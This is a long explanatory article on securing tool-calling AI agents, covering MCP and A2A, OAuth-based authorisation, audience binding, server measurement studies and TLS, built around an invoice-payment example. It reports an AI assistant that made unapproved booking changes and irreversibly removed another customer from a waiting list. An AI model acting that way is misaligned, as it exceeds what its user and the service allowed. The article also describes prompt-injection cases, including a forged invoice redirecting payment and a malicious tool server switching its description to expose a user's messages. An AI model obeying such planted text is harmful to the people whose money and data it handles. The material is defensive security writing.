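# Security of tool-calling agents: authentication, authorisation, sandboxing and message validation

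## Tool-calling agents and the ways they can be attacked or fail

A tool-calling agent is a program in which a language model chooses actions step by step and carries them out through tools. A tool may search a mailbox, query a database, run code or move money. To use a tool, the agent sends a tool call, a structured request that names an operation and gives its arguments. A separate program, the tool server, runs the calls it accepts.

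Most methods for securing these requests come from older areas of computer security. Authentication establishes who sent a request, and authorisation decides whether that sender may do what it asks. Encryption protects the request in transit, and a sandbox (a restricted environment) limits what the program carrying out the request can access. Validation checks the request's content, and quotas cap size, rate and cost. Agents complicate this because their behaviour depends on whatever text they have just read, so an agent with a proven identity and valid permissions can still send a harmful request.

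### The agent loop

A company might use two agents to help pay its suppliers. An orchestrator, the agent that divides up the work, passes each emailed invoice to a sub-agent, which reads it and returns the supplier, invoice number, amount and bank account. The orchestrator then sends a payment request to a payments tool server.

Each agent runs in a loop. The model reads its context, which holds its instructions, the user's request and the results of earlier steps, and proposes a tool call. Ordinary software around the model executes the call and adds the result to the context, which the model then reads before proposing the next step. The model only produces text, and most defences act after it proposes a call and before the software executes it.

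Nobody can write down the sequence of calls beforehand, because each call depends on results that do not exist yet. If an invoice lacks an account number, the sub-agent may look for an older invoice from the same supplier. If the supplier has changed its name, the orchestrator may query the supplier register. *Bounded Agents* (Muruaga, 2026) points out that the sequence emerges from a context that includes retrieved documents, tool outputs and messages from other agents, and that an attacker may have written any of these.

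In a prompt injection attack, an attacker places text in material the agent will read, and the model follows it as an instruction. For example, a forged invoice might contain a line telling the model to send the payment to another account. The attack works because the model receives the company's instructions and the invoice as text in the same context and cannot reliably tell which has authority.

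Testing an agent in advance cannot fully settle whether it will misuse its permissions. Shi, Du and colleagues (2025) prove in *SoK*, a survey of agent security, that no general method can decide this for every agent. They consider an agent instructed to simulate an arbitrary computer program and to perform a forbidden action if and only if that program eventually stops. A method that could classify every such agent as safe or unsafe would also solve the halting problem, the question of whether an arbitrary program ever stops, and no algorithm can do that. The theorem does not rule out a proof about one particular, limited agent, or the simpler approach of letting the agent propose any call and refusing a forbidden one when it is proposed.

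### MCP and A2A

The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which the AI company Anthropic published in November 2024, is the most widely used open standard for connecting agents to tool servers. The Model Context Protocol project (2026) reported nearly half a billion monthly downloads of its main software kits in July. Model Context Protocol's *Architecture* (2026), part of the official specification, defines three roles. The host is the application the user runs. It holds the full conversation, coordinates the model and enforces security policy. Clients run inside the host, and each connects to exactly one server. Servers provide the tools and, by design, should not see the whole conversation or other servers.

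The Model Context Protocol defines two standard ways for a client to connect to a server. For a local server, the client starts the server as a subprocess and exchanges messages with it through standard input and output, the text channels that an operating system gives every program. For a remote server, the client sends each message as an HTTP request to a single web address.

Messages follow JSON-RPC 2.0, a convention for calling a function in another program by means of structured text. The orchestrator's request to pay an invoice could look like this:

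```json
{
  "jsonrpc": "2.0",
  "id": 7,
  "method": "tools/call",
  "params": {
    "name": "pay_invoice",
    "arguments": {
      "supplier": "S-1042",
      "invoice": "2026-311",
      "account": "EXAMPLE-0417",
      "amount": 1840.00,
      "currency": "EUR"
    },
    "_meta": {
      "io.modelcontextprotocol/protocolVersion": "2026-07-28",
      "io.modelcontextprotocol/clientInfo": {
        "name": "invoice-orchestrator",
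        "version": "1.0"
      },
      "io.modelcontextprotocol/clientCapabilities": {}
    }
  }
}
```

- `jsonrpc` gives the version of the message convention.
- `id` lets the client match the reply to the request.
- `method` states the kind of request, here the use of a tool. Another method, `tools/list`, returns the tools on offer.
- `name` picks the tool.
- `arguments` supplies the tool's inputs. They have to fit the schema, a machine-readable description of fields and types that the server publishes for each tool.
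- `_meta` carries the protocol version, the name the client gives itself and the optional features it supports.

Nothing in this text proves who sent it, since any program can call itself `invoice-orchestrator`. The proof is in an access token that the client attaches to the HTTP request, outside the message.

The server replies with a result or an error that has the same `id` as the request. Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026) distinguishes malformed requests, which models can rarely fix, from execution errors, such as a date in the wrong format. Clients should pass execution errors back to the model so it can correct itself and try again.

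Agent2Agent (A2A) is a protocol for communication between agents. Google released it in April 2025 and gave it to the Linux Foundation that June, and version 1.0 followed in March 2026 (Ghumare, 2026, *A2A v1.0*). An agent publishes an Agent Card, a file that describes what it can do, where to reach it and how to authenticate. Other agents send it messages. Longer work becomes a task with its own identifier and a state, such as working, completed or waiting for authorisation. The output of a task is called an artifact. A2A does not expose the other agent's model, tools or plan to the client. In an example from Jones and Blount (2026), *Where A2A fits in the open agent ecosystem*, a restaurant manager's agent orders an ingredient from a supplier's agent through A2A and reads its own stock through MCP. The invoice orchestrator would use A2A in the same way if its sub-agent came from an outside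 vendor. The number of supporting organisations grew from about 50 to more than 150 in the first year, according to the Linux Foundation's *A2A Protocol Surpasses 150 Organizations, Lands in Major Cloud Platforms* (2026).

Standards for messages between agents are older than language models. The Foundation for Intelligent Physical Agents (FIPA) wrote a set of them in the late 1990s, including a specification for managing agent security. FIPA (2000) lists that specification as obsolete and names no successor. FIPA's message format had one security feature, an encryption field on the message's envelope. It could not prove a message's origin or detect changes to it, and the platform, not the agent, controlled the encryption. JADE, a Java framework for building such agents, later gained a security add-on called JADE-S. *Security for a Multi-Agent System based on JADE* (Vila, Schuster and Riera,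 accepted December 2006)
uses a prototype learning-management system to work through user authentication, encryption of exchanged data and authorisation for restricted services. The requirements have hardly changed since, but those agents ran code that a programmer had fixed. According to Shi and colleagues, conventional access control assumes that a program will keep to its defined logic once it has authenticated, and this assumption no longer holds.

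### Government guidance in 2026

On 20 May 2026 the US National Security Agency (NSA) released guidance on MCP alone. NSA's *Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2026) covers the protocol's design, the software that implements it and the way organisations run that software, and adds known cases and recommendations. The agency's verdict is that MCP's "rapid proliferation has outpaced the development of its security model". It compares MCP to early web protocols, which also left a great deal to the implementer. It groups the weaknesses under eight headings:

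- Access control: many implementations omit authentication, and those that include it often do not distinguish a sender who may read from one who may delete.
- Serialisation, the conversion of data into text for sending: receivers often accept structured content without strict checks, and it may contain code or prompts.
- Approval: a user consents to a server once, and the server can later change what it does without asking again.
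- Access tokens and sessions: the protocol does not require tokens to expire or rotate, which leaves room for replayed messages and hijacked sessions.
- Misconfiguration: a developer sets up a trivial server, for weather reports say, and someone later uses it for sensitive data with no isolation.
- Inconsistent behaviour: implementations treat the same context differently, and an attacker can prepare the context to steer an agent.
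- Audit logs: many implementations record little or nothing.
- Denial of service: floods of prompts, malformed inputs and recursive or needlessly complex tasks exhaust a server, and operators find them hard to tell from heavy legitimate use.

The NSA does not quantify "many" or "often", so its list shows what goes wrong but not how frequently. The list is based on real cases. Users of the GitHub tool server granted it blanket access to their code, which let a malicious or compromised tool copy material from private repositories into public ones. MCP Inspector, a program for testing servers, let attackers run code on the tester's machine until version 0.14.1 fixed the flaw.

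The NSA worked from the November 2025 version of MCP, and the July 2026 revision addresses part of its criticism. The agency had objected that MCP reversed the usual pattern in which clients make requests of servers. Under the revision, a server that needs something from the user returns a result asking for it, and the client repeats the call with the answer attached. The revision also removes sessions, so there is no longer a session identifier for an attacker to steal. It still allows servers without authentication, and Model Context Protocol gives such servers separate advice on protecting stored data.

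On 30 April, three weeks before the MCP guidance, the NSA, the US cyber security agency CISA, and agencies from Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom published wider advice, *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (Australian Signals Directorate, 2026). It sorts the risks into privilege, design and configuration, behaviour, structure, and accountability. The agencies want organisations to handle agents within their existing security frameworks and to use them only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks. Paying suppliers does not easily fit that description. The agencies also recommend that a human approve each high-impact action before the agent carries it out.

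### One payment request and its defences

The order of checks varies between deployments, but the request to pay 1,840 euros would typically go through the following sequence. The orchestrator's client first opens an encrypted channel to the payments service and verifies the service's certificate, so that nobody on the network can read or alter the message. The request then reaches a gateway, a server that checks traffic on its way to the tool server. The gateway checks the message's size and counts the orchestrator's recent calls, which takes little computation. Since the July revision, the tool's name also travels in an HTTP header, so the gateway can count calls to `pay_invoice` without reading the message body.

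The gateway then checks that the access token is genuine, unexpired and issued only for this payments service. Once it has identified the sender, it checks whether this orchestrator is authorised to pay this supplier this amount. If the orchestrator acts for an employee, the answer also depends on how much of the employee's authority it received. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners warn against making these authorisation decisions only once, at start-up, because an attacker can exploit an outdated permission.

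The payments server checks the arguments against the schema. It should also check what a schema cannot express, such as whether the account number matches the one on file for supplier S-1042. The code that makes the payment runs in a sandbox that lets it reach little besides the bank's interface. The reply then enters the orchestrator's context and could carry an injected instruction, so the NSA advises treating every output as untrusted input to the next step, even when it comes from a vetted component.

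### Adversaries and faults

Authentication is the right defence against an outside caller who tries to use the payments server without a valid credential, but it has to be switched on. The NSA recommends scanning internal networks for MCP servers that accept anyone. Authentication fails if the caller has stolen an access token, which is easier when a company leaves credentials unchanged for long periods or shares them among several agents. It also does little against a flood of requests, because the server uses resources to reject each one, so limits on request rate and size are needed too.

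A malicious tool server can attack the agent that connects to it. Authentication confirms only that the agent has reached the server it meant to reach. The server's tool descriptions and results go into the model's context, so it can inject instructions without breaking into anything. The NSA describes a demonstration in which researchers connected a malicious server to a client that also used a trusted WhatsApp server. The malicious server presented a harmless tool description at installation, then switched to one that induced the client to expose the user's messages. MCP's separation between servers did not help, because content from both servers entered the same model's context. An allow list of approved servers and checks on descriptions and results reduce the risk. If the server runs locally, a sandbox keeps it from accessing the user's files, but cannot stop it from sending deceptive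 replies.

A misled agent with valid credentials is the hardest case, and authentication does not stop it. Suppose the forged invoice works and the orchestrator follows the planted instruction. The request reaches the payments server from the right orchestrator, over an intact channel, with a genuine access token. Every identity check correctly passes, and a digital signature would only prove that the orchestrator sent the fraudulent request. The joint guidance describes a similar, invented scenario in which an attacker takes over a low-risk tool used by a procurement agent, uses the agent's broad rights to change contracts and approve payments, and leaves audit logs that look legitimate. Security specialists call such an agent a confused deputy, a trusted program that someone with less authority manipulates into acting for them.

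Authorisation does better because it limits what a fooled agent can do. Muruaga argues that the damage from prompt injection is fundamentally an authorisation problem: an agent that cannot send messages outside the company cannot leak documents, whatever it reads. Checking permissions one call at a time still leaves a gap, because an agent that may read confidential files and send external email can combine the two. Muruaga tested a system that tracks such combinations outside the model, inserting the attacker's call directly into the agent's run to simulate a successful injection. On AgentDojo, a public suite of simulated agent tasks, the success rate of data theft fell from between 75 and 100 per cent to zero, and that of attacks Muruaga classes as manipulation fell from 90.5 to 12.1 per cent. Harmful calls can still get through when they are within the agent's permissions and look relevant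 to its task, such as a payment to the wrong account by an agent whose job is to make payments. Catching them requires a content check or human review.

An attacker who controls a sub-agent can make it report a false account number in a valid message. Authentication and signatures keep out unknown agents and show afterwards which agent supplied the number, and a signed Agent Card shows that nobody has altered the card. But none of these measures checks whether the number is correct, and under A2A the orchestrator cannot inspect the sub-agent's internal workings to see where it came from. Narrow delegation limits the harm, since a sub-agent that only reads invoices needs no right to pay them. Comparing the account number with the supplier register would catch the substitution, but catching an inflated amount would also require a purchase order to compare it with.

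A broken agent can do harm without an attacker. The joint guidance describes a case in which a small flaw makes agents replan and hand tasks to each other repeatedly until they strain the system's resources. Limits on call rate and cost contain such a loop, but they are less effective when an agent wrongly repeats a call just once. If the payments server pays an invoice but its reply is lost, the orchestrator may well try again, and the NSA notes that MCP does not itself ensure that a repeated request has the same effect as a single one. Two payments fall within any sensible rate limit, so the server has to check whether it has already paid invoice 2026-311.

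Authorisation matters for non-malicious agents too. In August 2026 the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) drew attention to an ABC News report about an AI assistant that a user had asked to book gym classes. The assistant made unapproved changes in the booking system to reserve classes outside the permitted period. It also removed another customer from a waiting list and could not undo the removal. Identifying the assistant's user would not have prevented either action, but a booking server that enforced its own time limits and let customers change only their own entries would probably have refused both.

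## How an agent proves its identity to a tool server

The payments server recognises the orchestrator by the access token attached to its request. For remote servers, MCP follows OAuth 2.1 for obtaining and checking access tokens. OAuth 2.1 is a draft internet standard that lets a user give a program limited access to a service without sharing a password. In the invoice example, the user is an employee in the accounts department, and the client is the software that connects the orchestrator to the payments server. A separate service, the authorisation server, signs the employee in and issues the token. The company may run it alongside the payments server or use an outside login provider.

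The Model Context Protocol's *Authorization*, part of the specification of 28 July 2026, defines the steps an agent follows to prove its identity to a tool server. A companion document, *Authorization Security Considerations*, lists the attacks that these steps should prevent.

### The refused request and the search for the authorisation server

The orchestrator has no access token when it first contacts the payments server, so the server refuses the request:

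```http
HTTP/1.1 401 Unauthorized
WWW-Authenticate: Bearer
  resource_metadata="https://payments.example/.well-known/oauth-protected-resource/mcp",
  scope="invoices:pay"
```

The refusal keeps out anonymous callers. Its `scope` value is the permission the request needs, so the client asks for no more than that at the start. The `resource_metadata` value is the address of a file in which the payments server lists the authorisation servers it accepts. If the refusal contains no address, the client looks in two standard locations on the payments server. The Agentic AI Foundation, the Linux Foundation body that hosts MCP, points out that because the list comes from the tool server itself, the agent does not have to guess which authorisation server to use, and nobody can trick it into using the wrong one.

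The client then downloads the authorisation server's metadata file, which gives the addresses for signing in and for collecting access tokens. Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Server Discovery* (2026) says the client must discard the file unless its `issuer` value is identical to the identifier the client used to build the file's address. Without this check, an attacker could publish a file that combines a legitimate server's name with the attacker's own addresses. The check cannot show that the tool server is trustworthy, because a malicious tool server can name a malicious authorisation server whose metadata is consistent.

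### Registration, consent and the one-time code

Before asking the employee for consent, the authorisation server needs a name to display for the client and a redirect address where the browser will deliver the result. An attacker who could change the redirect address would receive the result in the orchestrator's place. The authorisation server must therefore accept a redirect address only if it exactly matches a registered one.

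Model Context Protocol's *Client Registration* (2026) sets an order of preference for clients. A client first uses an identifier that its developer arranged in advance, if there is one. This would suit a company that runs both the orchestrator and the payments server. Otherwise it uses a client metadata document, a file that the developer publishes on the web and whose address serves as the client's identifier. Open registration, in which any program can register itself automatically, is a fallback for authorisation servers that do not support such documents. A metadata document for the orchestrator could look like this:

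```json
{
  "client_id": "https://orchestrator.example/client.json",
  "client_name": "Invoice orchestrator",
  "redirect_uris": ["https://orchestrator.example/callback"],
  "grant_types": ["authorization_code"],
  "response_types": ["code"],
  "token_endpoint_auth_method": "none"
}
```

The authorisation server downloads the file and checks that the `client_id` inside matches the file's address. It also checks that the redirect address in the client's request is listed in the file. The value `none` means that the client has no password. Many MCP clients run on users' computers, where they cannot reliably keep a password secret.

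The client now opens the employee's browser at the authorisation server. The employee signs in there and approves the request, so the orchestrator never handles the employee's password. The consent page must show the hostname of the redirect address, which gives the employee a chance to notice if the result is going somewhere unexpected.

The browser returns with an authorisation code, which the client exchanges for an access token over a direct connection to the authorisation server. A code that passes through a browser can leak, for example to another program on the same computer. Proof Key for Code Exchange (PKCE) makes a leaked code useless on its own:

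1. The client generates a long random string *v*, the verifier, and keeps it secret.
2. It computes the challenge *c* = BASE64URL(SHA-256(*v*)) and sends only *c* when it opens the browser. SHA-256 is a one-way function, so nobody can work out *v* from *c*. BASE64URL only rewrites the result in characters that are safe in a web address.
3. The authorisation server stores *c* with the code it issues.
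4. The client sends the code and *v* to the authorisation server, which computes the challenge again and issues an access token only if the result equals *c*.

PKCE also has a weaker variant, `plain`, in which the challenge is the verifier itself, so an attacker who reads the first request can redeem a leaked authorisation code. MCP clients must use the SHA-256 form whenever they can and stop if the authorisation server's metadata does not list PKCE support.

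The client should also include a random `state` value in its request and discard any response that does not return it. Otherwise an attacker could send the client a response from a sign-in the employee never started and connect the orchestrator to an account the attacker chose.

When an orchestrator pays invoices overnight, no employee is there to sign in through the browser. The authorisation server may therefore also issue a refresh token, a longer-lived credential that the client uses to get new access tokens without another sign-in. If the client has no password of its own, the authorisation server must replace the refresh token regularly to limit the use of a stolen copy. An agent that acts for the company rather than for a particular employee can use a variant called client credentials, in which the client authenticates directly to the authorisation server without a user.

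### Issuer validation

Clients that use several authorisation servers are also exposed to mix-up attacks, in which an attacker tricks the client into sending one server's authorisation code to another. Suppose the orchestrator also uses a document-conversion server from an outside vendor, and an attacker controls the vendor's authorisation server. When the orchestrator begins a sign-in with the vendor, the attacker diverts the employee to the company's genuine authorisation server, which returns a genuine code. The orchestrator still has the vendor's sign-in on record, so it sends the code to the attacker. PKCE does not prevent this, because the client sends the verifier along with the code.

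RFC 9207, an internet standard, counters the attack by having the authorisation server return its issuer identifier with the code, in a parameter called `iss`. Before opening the browser, the client takes the issuer from the validated metadata of the authorisation server it has chosen and stores it with the PKCE verifier for the same request. When the response arrives, the client compares `iss` with the stored issuer before sending the code anywhere. In the example, `iss` identifies the company's server but the stored issuer is the vendor's, so the client drops the code.

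The two values must match character for character. The client must not ignore differences in capital letters, default port numbers or trailing slashes. If the values differ in an error response, the client must not act on the error or display its text, which could come from the attacker.

A client can validate the issuer only if the authorisation server sends `iss`, which the July specification recommends but does not require. Clients must check `iss` whenever it is present. A server that sends it must announce this in its metadata, and the client then rejects any response without it. If a server neither announces nor sends `iss`, the client proceeds without the check, and a mix-up attack remains possible. A future revision of Model Context Protocol is expected to require authorisation servers to send `iss`.

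### Audience binding

If the code and verifier are valid, the authorisation server issues an access token. RFC 8707 defines a way to restrict that token to one service, called its audience.

The client names the service in a `resource` parameter, which holds the full address of the payments server. It must send this parameter both when it opens the browser and when it exchanges the code. The authorisation server then writes the audience into the access token. OAuth leaves the format of access tokens open, but many authorisation servers use signed JSON, which might contain the following:

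```json
{
  "iss": "https://login.example",
  "sub": "employee-27",
  "client_id": "https://orchestrator.example/client.json",
  "aud": "https://payments.example/mcp",
  "scope": "invoices:pay",
  "exp": 1785312000
}
```

Here `iss` is the issuer, `sub` is the employee, `aud` is the audience and `exp` is the expiry time in seconds since the start of 1970. The payments server must confirm that the access token was meant for it before processing the request.

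Suppose the same authorisation server also issues access tokens for a meeting-room booking server, and an attacker takes over the booking server. The attacker can collect the access tokens that arrive with booking requests and send one to the payments server. The token has a genuine signature and has not expired, but the payments server refuses it because the token's audience is the booking server. For the same reason, a tool server must not forward a client's access token to another service.

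Clients must send `resource` even to authorisation servers that do not support it. Such a server may issue an access token with no audience, and the payments server must then reject the token unless it can verify in some other way that it is the intended recipient. Audience binding cannot stop a thief from using a stolen payments access token at the payments server, because these tokens work for whoever holds them. MCP therefore requires secure token storage and recommends short token lifetimes.

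### The check on every request

The client attaches the access token to every HTTP request, always in a header and never in the web address:

```http
POST /mcp HTTP/1.1
Host: payments.example
Authorization: Bearer <access token>
MCP-Protocol-Version: 2026-07-28
Mcp-Method: tools/call
Mcp-Name: pay_invoice
```

The payments server checks the access token on every request. It returns status 401 if the token is invalid or expired, and 403 if the token is valid but lacks the required permission.

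Before July 2026, a client began with an `initialize` handshake, and the server could assign a session identifier for the client to repeat in later requests. Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026) lists both as removed. Every request now carries the protocol version and client details that the handshake used to establish. Any copy of a server can therefore handle any request without shared storage, according to the release announcement from Model Context Protocol (2026).

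With this change, a server also can no longer accept a protocol session in place of a valid access token. If a server has to remember something between calls, such as a half-finished batch of payments, it gives the client an identifier, which the model passes back as an ordinary tool argument. Injected text in the model's context could influence how the model uses that identifier. The server should therefore treat it only as a reference number and still check that the holder of the access token is allowed to use that batch.

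### How the rules developed

MCP had no authorisation framework when Anthropic published it in November 2024. *A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) attributes this gap to MCP's origins as a way to connect local tools, and traces the rules through the next three revisions. The March 2025 revision introduced OAuth 2.1, required clients to use PKCE and recommended open registration. The June 2025 revision added the file that names a tool server's authorisation servers, the `resource` parameter and the audience check. The November 2025 revision recommended client metadata documents for registration and reduced open registration to an option (Model Context Protocol, 2025).

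The July 2026 revision was the fifth release of the specification, according to Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026). Besides removing sessions, it introduced issuer validation and formally deprecated open registration. It also clarified that when a client registers with an authorisation server, it must store the credentials it receives under that server's name and use them only with that server. Otherwise a tool server could switch to a hostile authorisation server and collect credentials issued by a legitimate one.

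Deployed servers appear to lag well behind these rules. Censys, a company that scans the internet, had found 12,520 MCP services by 28 April 2026, four days after it began looking. According to its report *MCP Servers on the Internet*, 89.4 per cent reported the March 2025 version of the protocol, which lacks the audience check, and only 0.7 per cent reported the November 2025 version. The 89.4 per cent figure may overstate how old the software is, because a server that supports several versions normally replies with the one the client proposed.

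### Why MCP is abandoning open registration

Open registration, formally Dynamic Client Registration, lets a client send its name and redirect addresses to a public endpoint and receive an identifier at once. It solved the problem that developers cannot register a client in advance with every authorisation server its users might need, because a user can paste the address of any tool server into any MCP client. Slides from the IETF, which maintains the OAuth standards, describe the same problem for apps that connect to self-hosted services such as Mastodon and WordPress.

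Model Context Protocol gives several practical reasons for moving away from this method. Each installation of a client creates its own record, so an administrator may see hundreds or thousands of entries for one application. An authorisation server has no safe way to tell a client that its registration has expired. The registration endpoint writes to a database without authenticating anyone, so an attacker can flood it. The method also creates a security problem, because a malicious program can register under the name of a familiar application with a redirect address that the attacker controls. The user then sees the familiar name on the consent page.

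Client metadata documents remove the need for a registration endpoint and its database. An application has one identifier wherever it runs. Its redirect addresses come from a file on the developer's own domain, so an attacker cannot add one without control of that domain. Administrators can also allow or refuse clients by domain. But developers have to host a file, and authorisation servers have to download files from addresses that strangers supply. An attacker could supply an address inside the server's own network, so the server has to block internal addresses and limit the size and duration of downloads.

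A metadata document cannot prove that a desktop program is genuine. Desktop programs usually receive the authorisation code at `localhost`, an address that every computer uses for itself. A malicious program on the user's computer can therefore impersonate a legitimate client and receive the code at the same address. According to the Model Context Protocol specification, the authorisation server then receives the correct document and the user sees the correct name. The specification recommends an extra warning when a client has only `localhost` redirect addresses. A short-lived signed statement from the developer's server confirming the client's identity would give stronger protection, and in the longer term the operating system could confirm that a program is authentic.

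Open registration still works for authorisation servers that have not adopted metadata documents. The MCP project plans to remove the method in a later version, and its deprecation policy guarantees at least twelve months' notice.

### Optional authorisation, local servers and static keys

Authorisation is optional in the Model Context Protocol (MCP), as it already was in the June 2025 specification. A remote server that supports authorisation should follow the OAuth procedure, but a server that accepts every caller also conforms to the specification. It is therefore misleading to describe OAuth as mandatory for remote MCP servers, because the requirements apply only to servers that support authorisation.

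When authentication is optional, operators can expose tool servers by accident. For example, mcp-router, which puts several MCP servers behind a single address, accepted connections from any network by default and required a credential only if the operator had turned that setting on. Anyone who could reach the port could reach every server behind it. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-81094* (2026), an advisory from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, rates the flaw as critical. Version 0.6.3 accepts only local connections by default and will not start on any other address without a credential.

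A local server exchanges messages only with the client that started it, so no network caller can connect to it. MCP advises such servers to take credentials from their environment (the settings that the operating system passes to a program when it starts) instead of using the OAuth procedure. A local payments server might read the key for the bank's interface this way. That key identifies the company to the bank but does not identify the agent to the payments server, which relies on the operating system to keep other programs out of the channel.

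Many remote servers use static API keys, fixed strings that an operator issues and the client sends with every request. A key is simple to set up and suits an unattended program with one owner, but it lacks several properties of an OAuth access token:

- It usually works until someone revokes it, while the access token expires by itself.
- It often identifies an account or a program and not the employee for whom the agent is acting.
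- It has no standard audience field, so a service that shares keys with another cannot tell which of them a key was meant for.
- Keys have no standard procedure for sign-in and consent, so someone has to copy each key into each client by hand.

Some operators also choose poor keys. Padilla (2026), in *Exposed by Design*, reports that the static credentials in his vulnerability filings were often predictable or empty. Such credentials give no more protection than an open server. Static keys remain in use partly because some systems accept nothing else. *A Gateway Architecture for Enterprise MCP Authentication* (2026) gives the example of a company whose data warehouse supports OAuth but whose automation engine takes only a static key, so its MCP servers need both.

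### Flaws in servers that use OAuth

Zhou and colleagues measured how remote servers authenticate their callers. They searched FOFA and Shodan, two search engines for internet-connected systems, and found 28,715 candidate addresses. They sent each one an MCP handshake and kept the 7,973 that gave a valid response. A manual check of a random sample of 100 found one false positive. Of the 7,973 servers, 40.55 per cent exposed their tools with no authentication, 29.00 per cent used static keys and 30.45 per cent used OAuth.

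Most of the open servers that Zhou and colleagues sampled were tests or demonstrations without apparent sensitive data. But one was a customer-management server, meant for internal use, that let anyone who connected query more than 5,000 records containing names, email addresses, phone numbers and physical addresses.

They then tested OAuth servers in depth, but only those with open registration, because they could not automate the test where a client had to register by hand. Of the 2,428 OAuth servers, 1,118 advertised open registration. After the removal of duplicates, failed connections, servers behind strict company access controls and other unsuitable cases, 119 remained. All 119 had at least one flaw. The researchers confirmed 325 flaws of nine types:

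| Category | Flaw | Servers affected, of 119 |
|---|---|---|
| Open registration | Accepts any redirect address from an anonymous applicant | 114 |
| Open registration | Accepts a client identifier that nobody has registered | 12 |
| Clients on users' devices | Allows PKCE to be absent or weakened | 81 |
| Clients on users' devices | Does not show the redirect address on the consent page | 72 |
| Access to an outside service | Drops PKCE when it contacts that service | 12 |
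| Access to an outside service | Keeps routing details where an attacker can alter them | 7 |
| General OAuth errors | Checks redirect addresses too loosely | 28 |
| General OAuth errors | Accepts the same authorisation code twice | 6 |
| General OAuth errors | Uses a missing or predictable `state` value | 3 |

The counts by type add up to 335, slightly more than the paper's total. The category for outside services concerns tool servers that also act as OAuth clients, such as one that signs in to Notion on the user's behalf. Of the 119 servers, 81 worked this way. This adds a second sign-in, whose protections have to match those of the first.

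Several flaws can lead to account takeover, usually after an attacker persuades a user to open a link and approve a request. An attacker can also combine flaws. Loose checking of redirect addresses lets an authorisation code reach the attacker, and missing PKCE lets the attacker redeem it. The researchers obtained nine CVE identifiers (entries in the public register of software vulnerabilities), seven of them for open registration with unrestricted redirect addresses.

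All 119 tested servers were flawed, but this result cannot be generalised to all MCP servers. The tested servers make up about five per cent of the OAuth servers, and all of them offered open registration, the source of the most common flaw. Servers that accept only clients registered in advance, or that sit behind strict company controls, may be more secure. OAuth services outside MCP also have similar problems. Zhou and colleagues cite an earlier study in which 97 of 100 OAuth providers left at least one known threat unaddressed, and attackers could bypass PKCE at 43 per cent of the providers that supported it.

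### How many servers require authentication

In July 2026 Padilla ran four scans over nine days, using eleven sources that included certificate records, software registries and MCP directories. He confirmed 640 different servers and audited 414 of them, of which 380 (91.8 per cent) had no OAuth. Of 464 servers, 193 (41.6 per cent) disappeared between the third scan and the fourth, three days later. Padilla attributes this mainly to short-lived deployments, such as previews of unfinished software and servers on developers' laptops.

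Padilla's 91.8 per cent and the 40.55 per cent that Zhou and colleagues found measure different things, so they do not conflict. Zhou and colleagues counted only servers that needed no credential, while Padilla counted all servers without OAuth, including those that required a static key. On Padilla's measure, the share in the larger study by Zhou and colleagues would be 69.55 per cent. On Zhou and colleagues' measure, the share in Padilla's third scan was about 23 per cent, or 106 of 464 servers.

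Differences in sampling help explain the remaining gap. Padilla confirmed a server only if it answered an opening handshake without a credential. This excluded servers that follow the OAuth procedure and refuse the first request with an authentication error, which raises the share without OAuth among the 414 he confirmed. Zhou and colleagues relied on search engines that may miss servers behind firewalls or content delivery networks, which many commercial services place in front of their machines.

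That omission could matter a great deal, because 65 of the 76 reachable servers in *Characterizing Network Centralization and Observability in the Remote MCP Ecosystem* (Sohail, 2026) were on the network of Cloudflare, a large provider of such intermediaries. The paper used June 2025 data on servers from two public registries, and found that 63 of the 76 required authentication and only seven were open. Smithery, a hosting platform that applies OAuth at its own gateway, hosted 56 of the servers, of which 53 required authentication and none was open. Of the 20 hosted elsewhere, 10 required authentication and seven were open.

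*MCP Server Security Best Practices & OAuth Guide (2026 Data)* (Aleinikov, 2026) gives a more recent count, covering 8,774 hosted servers in the AllMCPs directory on 30 November 2026. Of these, 53 per cent returned their list of tools without authentication, 34 per cent used OAuth and 6 per cent used API keys. A server may show its list to anyone but still require a credential to run a tool, so 53 per cent is an upper estimate of the share that are fully open.

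| Study | Date | No credential required | OAuth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sohail | Data from June 2025 | 9% of 76 | 83% required authentication; method not separated |
| Zhou and colleagues | Published May 2026 | 40.55% of 7,973 | 30.45% of 7,973 |
| Padilla | Data from July 2026 | 23% of 464 | 8% of 414 |
| Aleinikov | Data from November 2026 | 53% of 8,774, for the tool list | 34% of 8,774 |

These figures do not form a trend, because each study found its servers differently. The rate at which servers go offline varies as much. Among servers that joined the AllMCPs directory in September, only 6 per cent of the hosted ones were offline by the end of November, a far smaller share than Padilla lost in three days. Scanning methods will also have to change. Zhou and colleagues and Padilla both recognised servers by the `initialize` handshake, which the July specification removed, so the same scan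 today could miss a server that supports only the new version.

The danger of an open server depends on what its tools can do. Censys classified 687 of the 12,520 services it counted as offering control over a computer system, and about 90 listed tools with names such as `run_command`. Censys did not run any of the tools, and some exposed servers are probably decoys or templates with nothing behind them.

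Padilla attributes the lack of authentication to defaults. Developers can put a server online without protection using a short command, much as early versions of the databases Elasticsearch and Redis accepted anyone who could connect. He recommends that MCP's software kits require OAuth on network servers unless the developer turns it off. Sohail's results fit that explanation, although developers who care more about security may also be more likely to choose a platform that enforces authentication. Authentication also makes outside inspection harder, because a scanner without credentials cannot read a protected server's tool descriptions to look for injected instructions. Sohail could inspect only the seven open servers and found nothing malicious in them.

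## Encrypted channels and signed messages between agents

An access token shows a payments server which client sent a request and for which employee. It does not hide the request from others on the network or reveal whether someone changed the account number on the way. Transport Layer Security (TLS), the encryption behind HTTPS, does both, but only on a single connection. A request that passes through gateways and other agents crosses several connections, so protecting it all the way requires signing the message itself or encrypting it so that only the final recipient can decrypt it.

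### Where TLS protection ends

When the orchestrator's client connects, the payments service presents a certificate from a certificate authority confirming that a public key belongs to `payments.example`. The service proves that it holds the matching private key, and the two sides agree on session keys that an eavesdropper cannot work out. They then encrypt each piece of data, number it and attach a check value. An attacker on the network cannot read the payment, change its amount or send a recorded copy again. The exception is early data, an optional feature of TLS 1.3 that lets a client send a request before the handshake finishes. An attacker can replay early data, so a payments server should refuse it.

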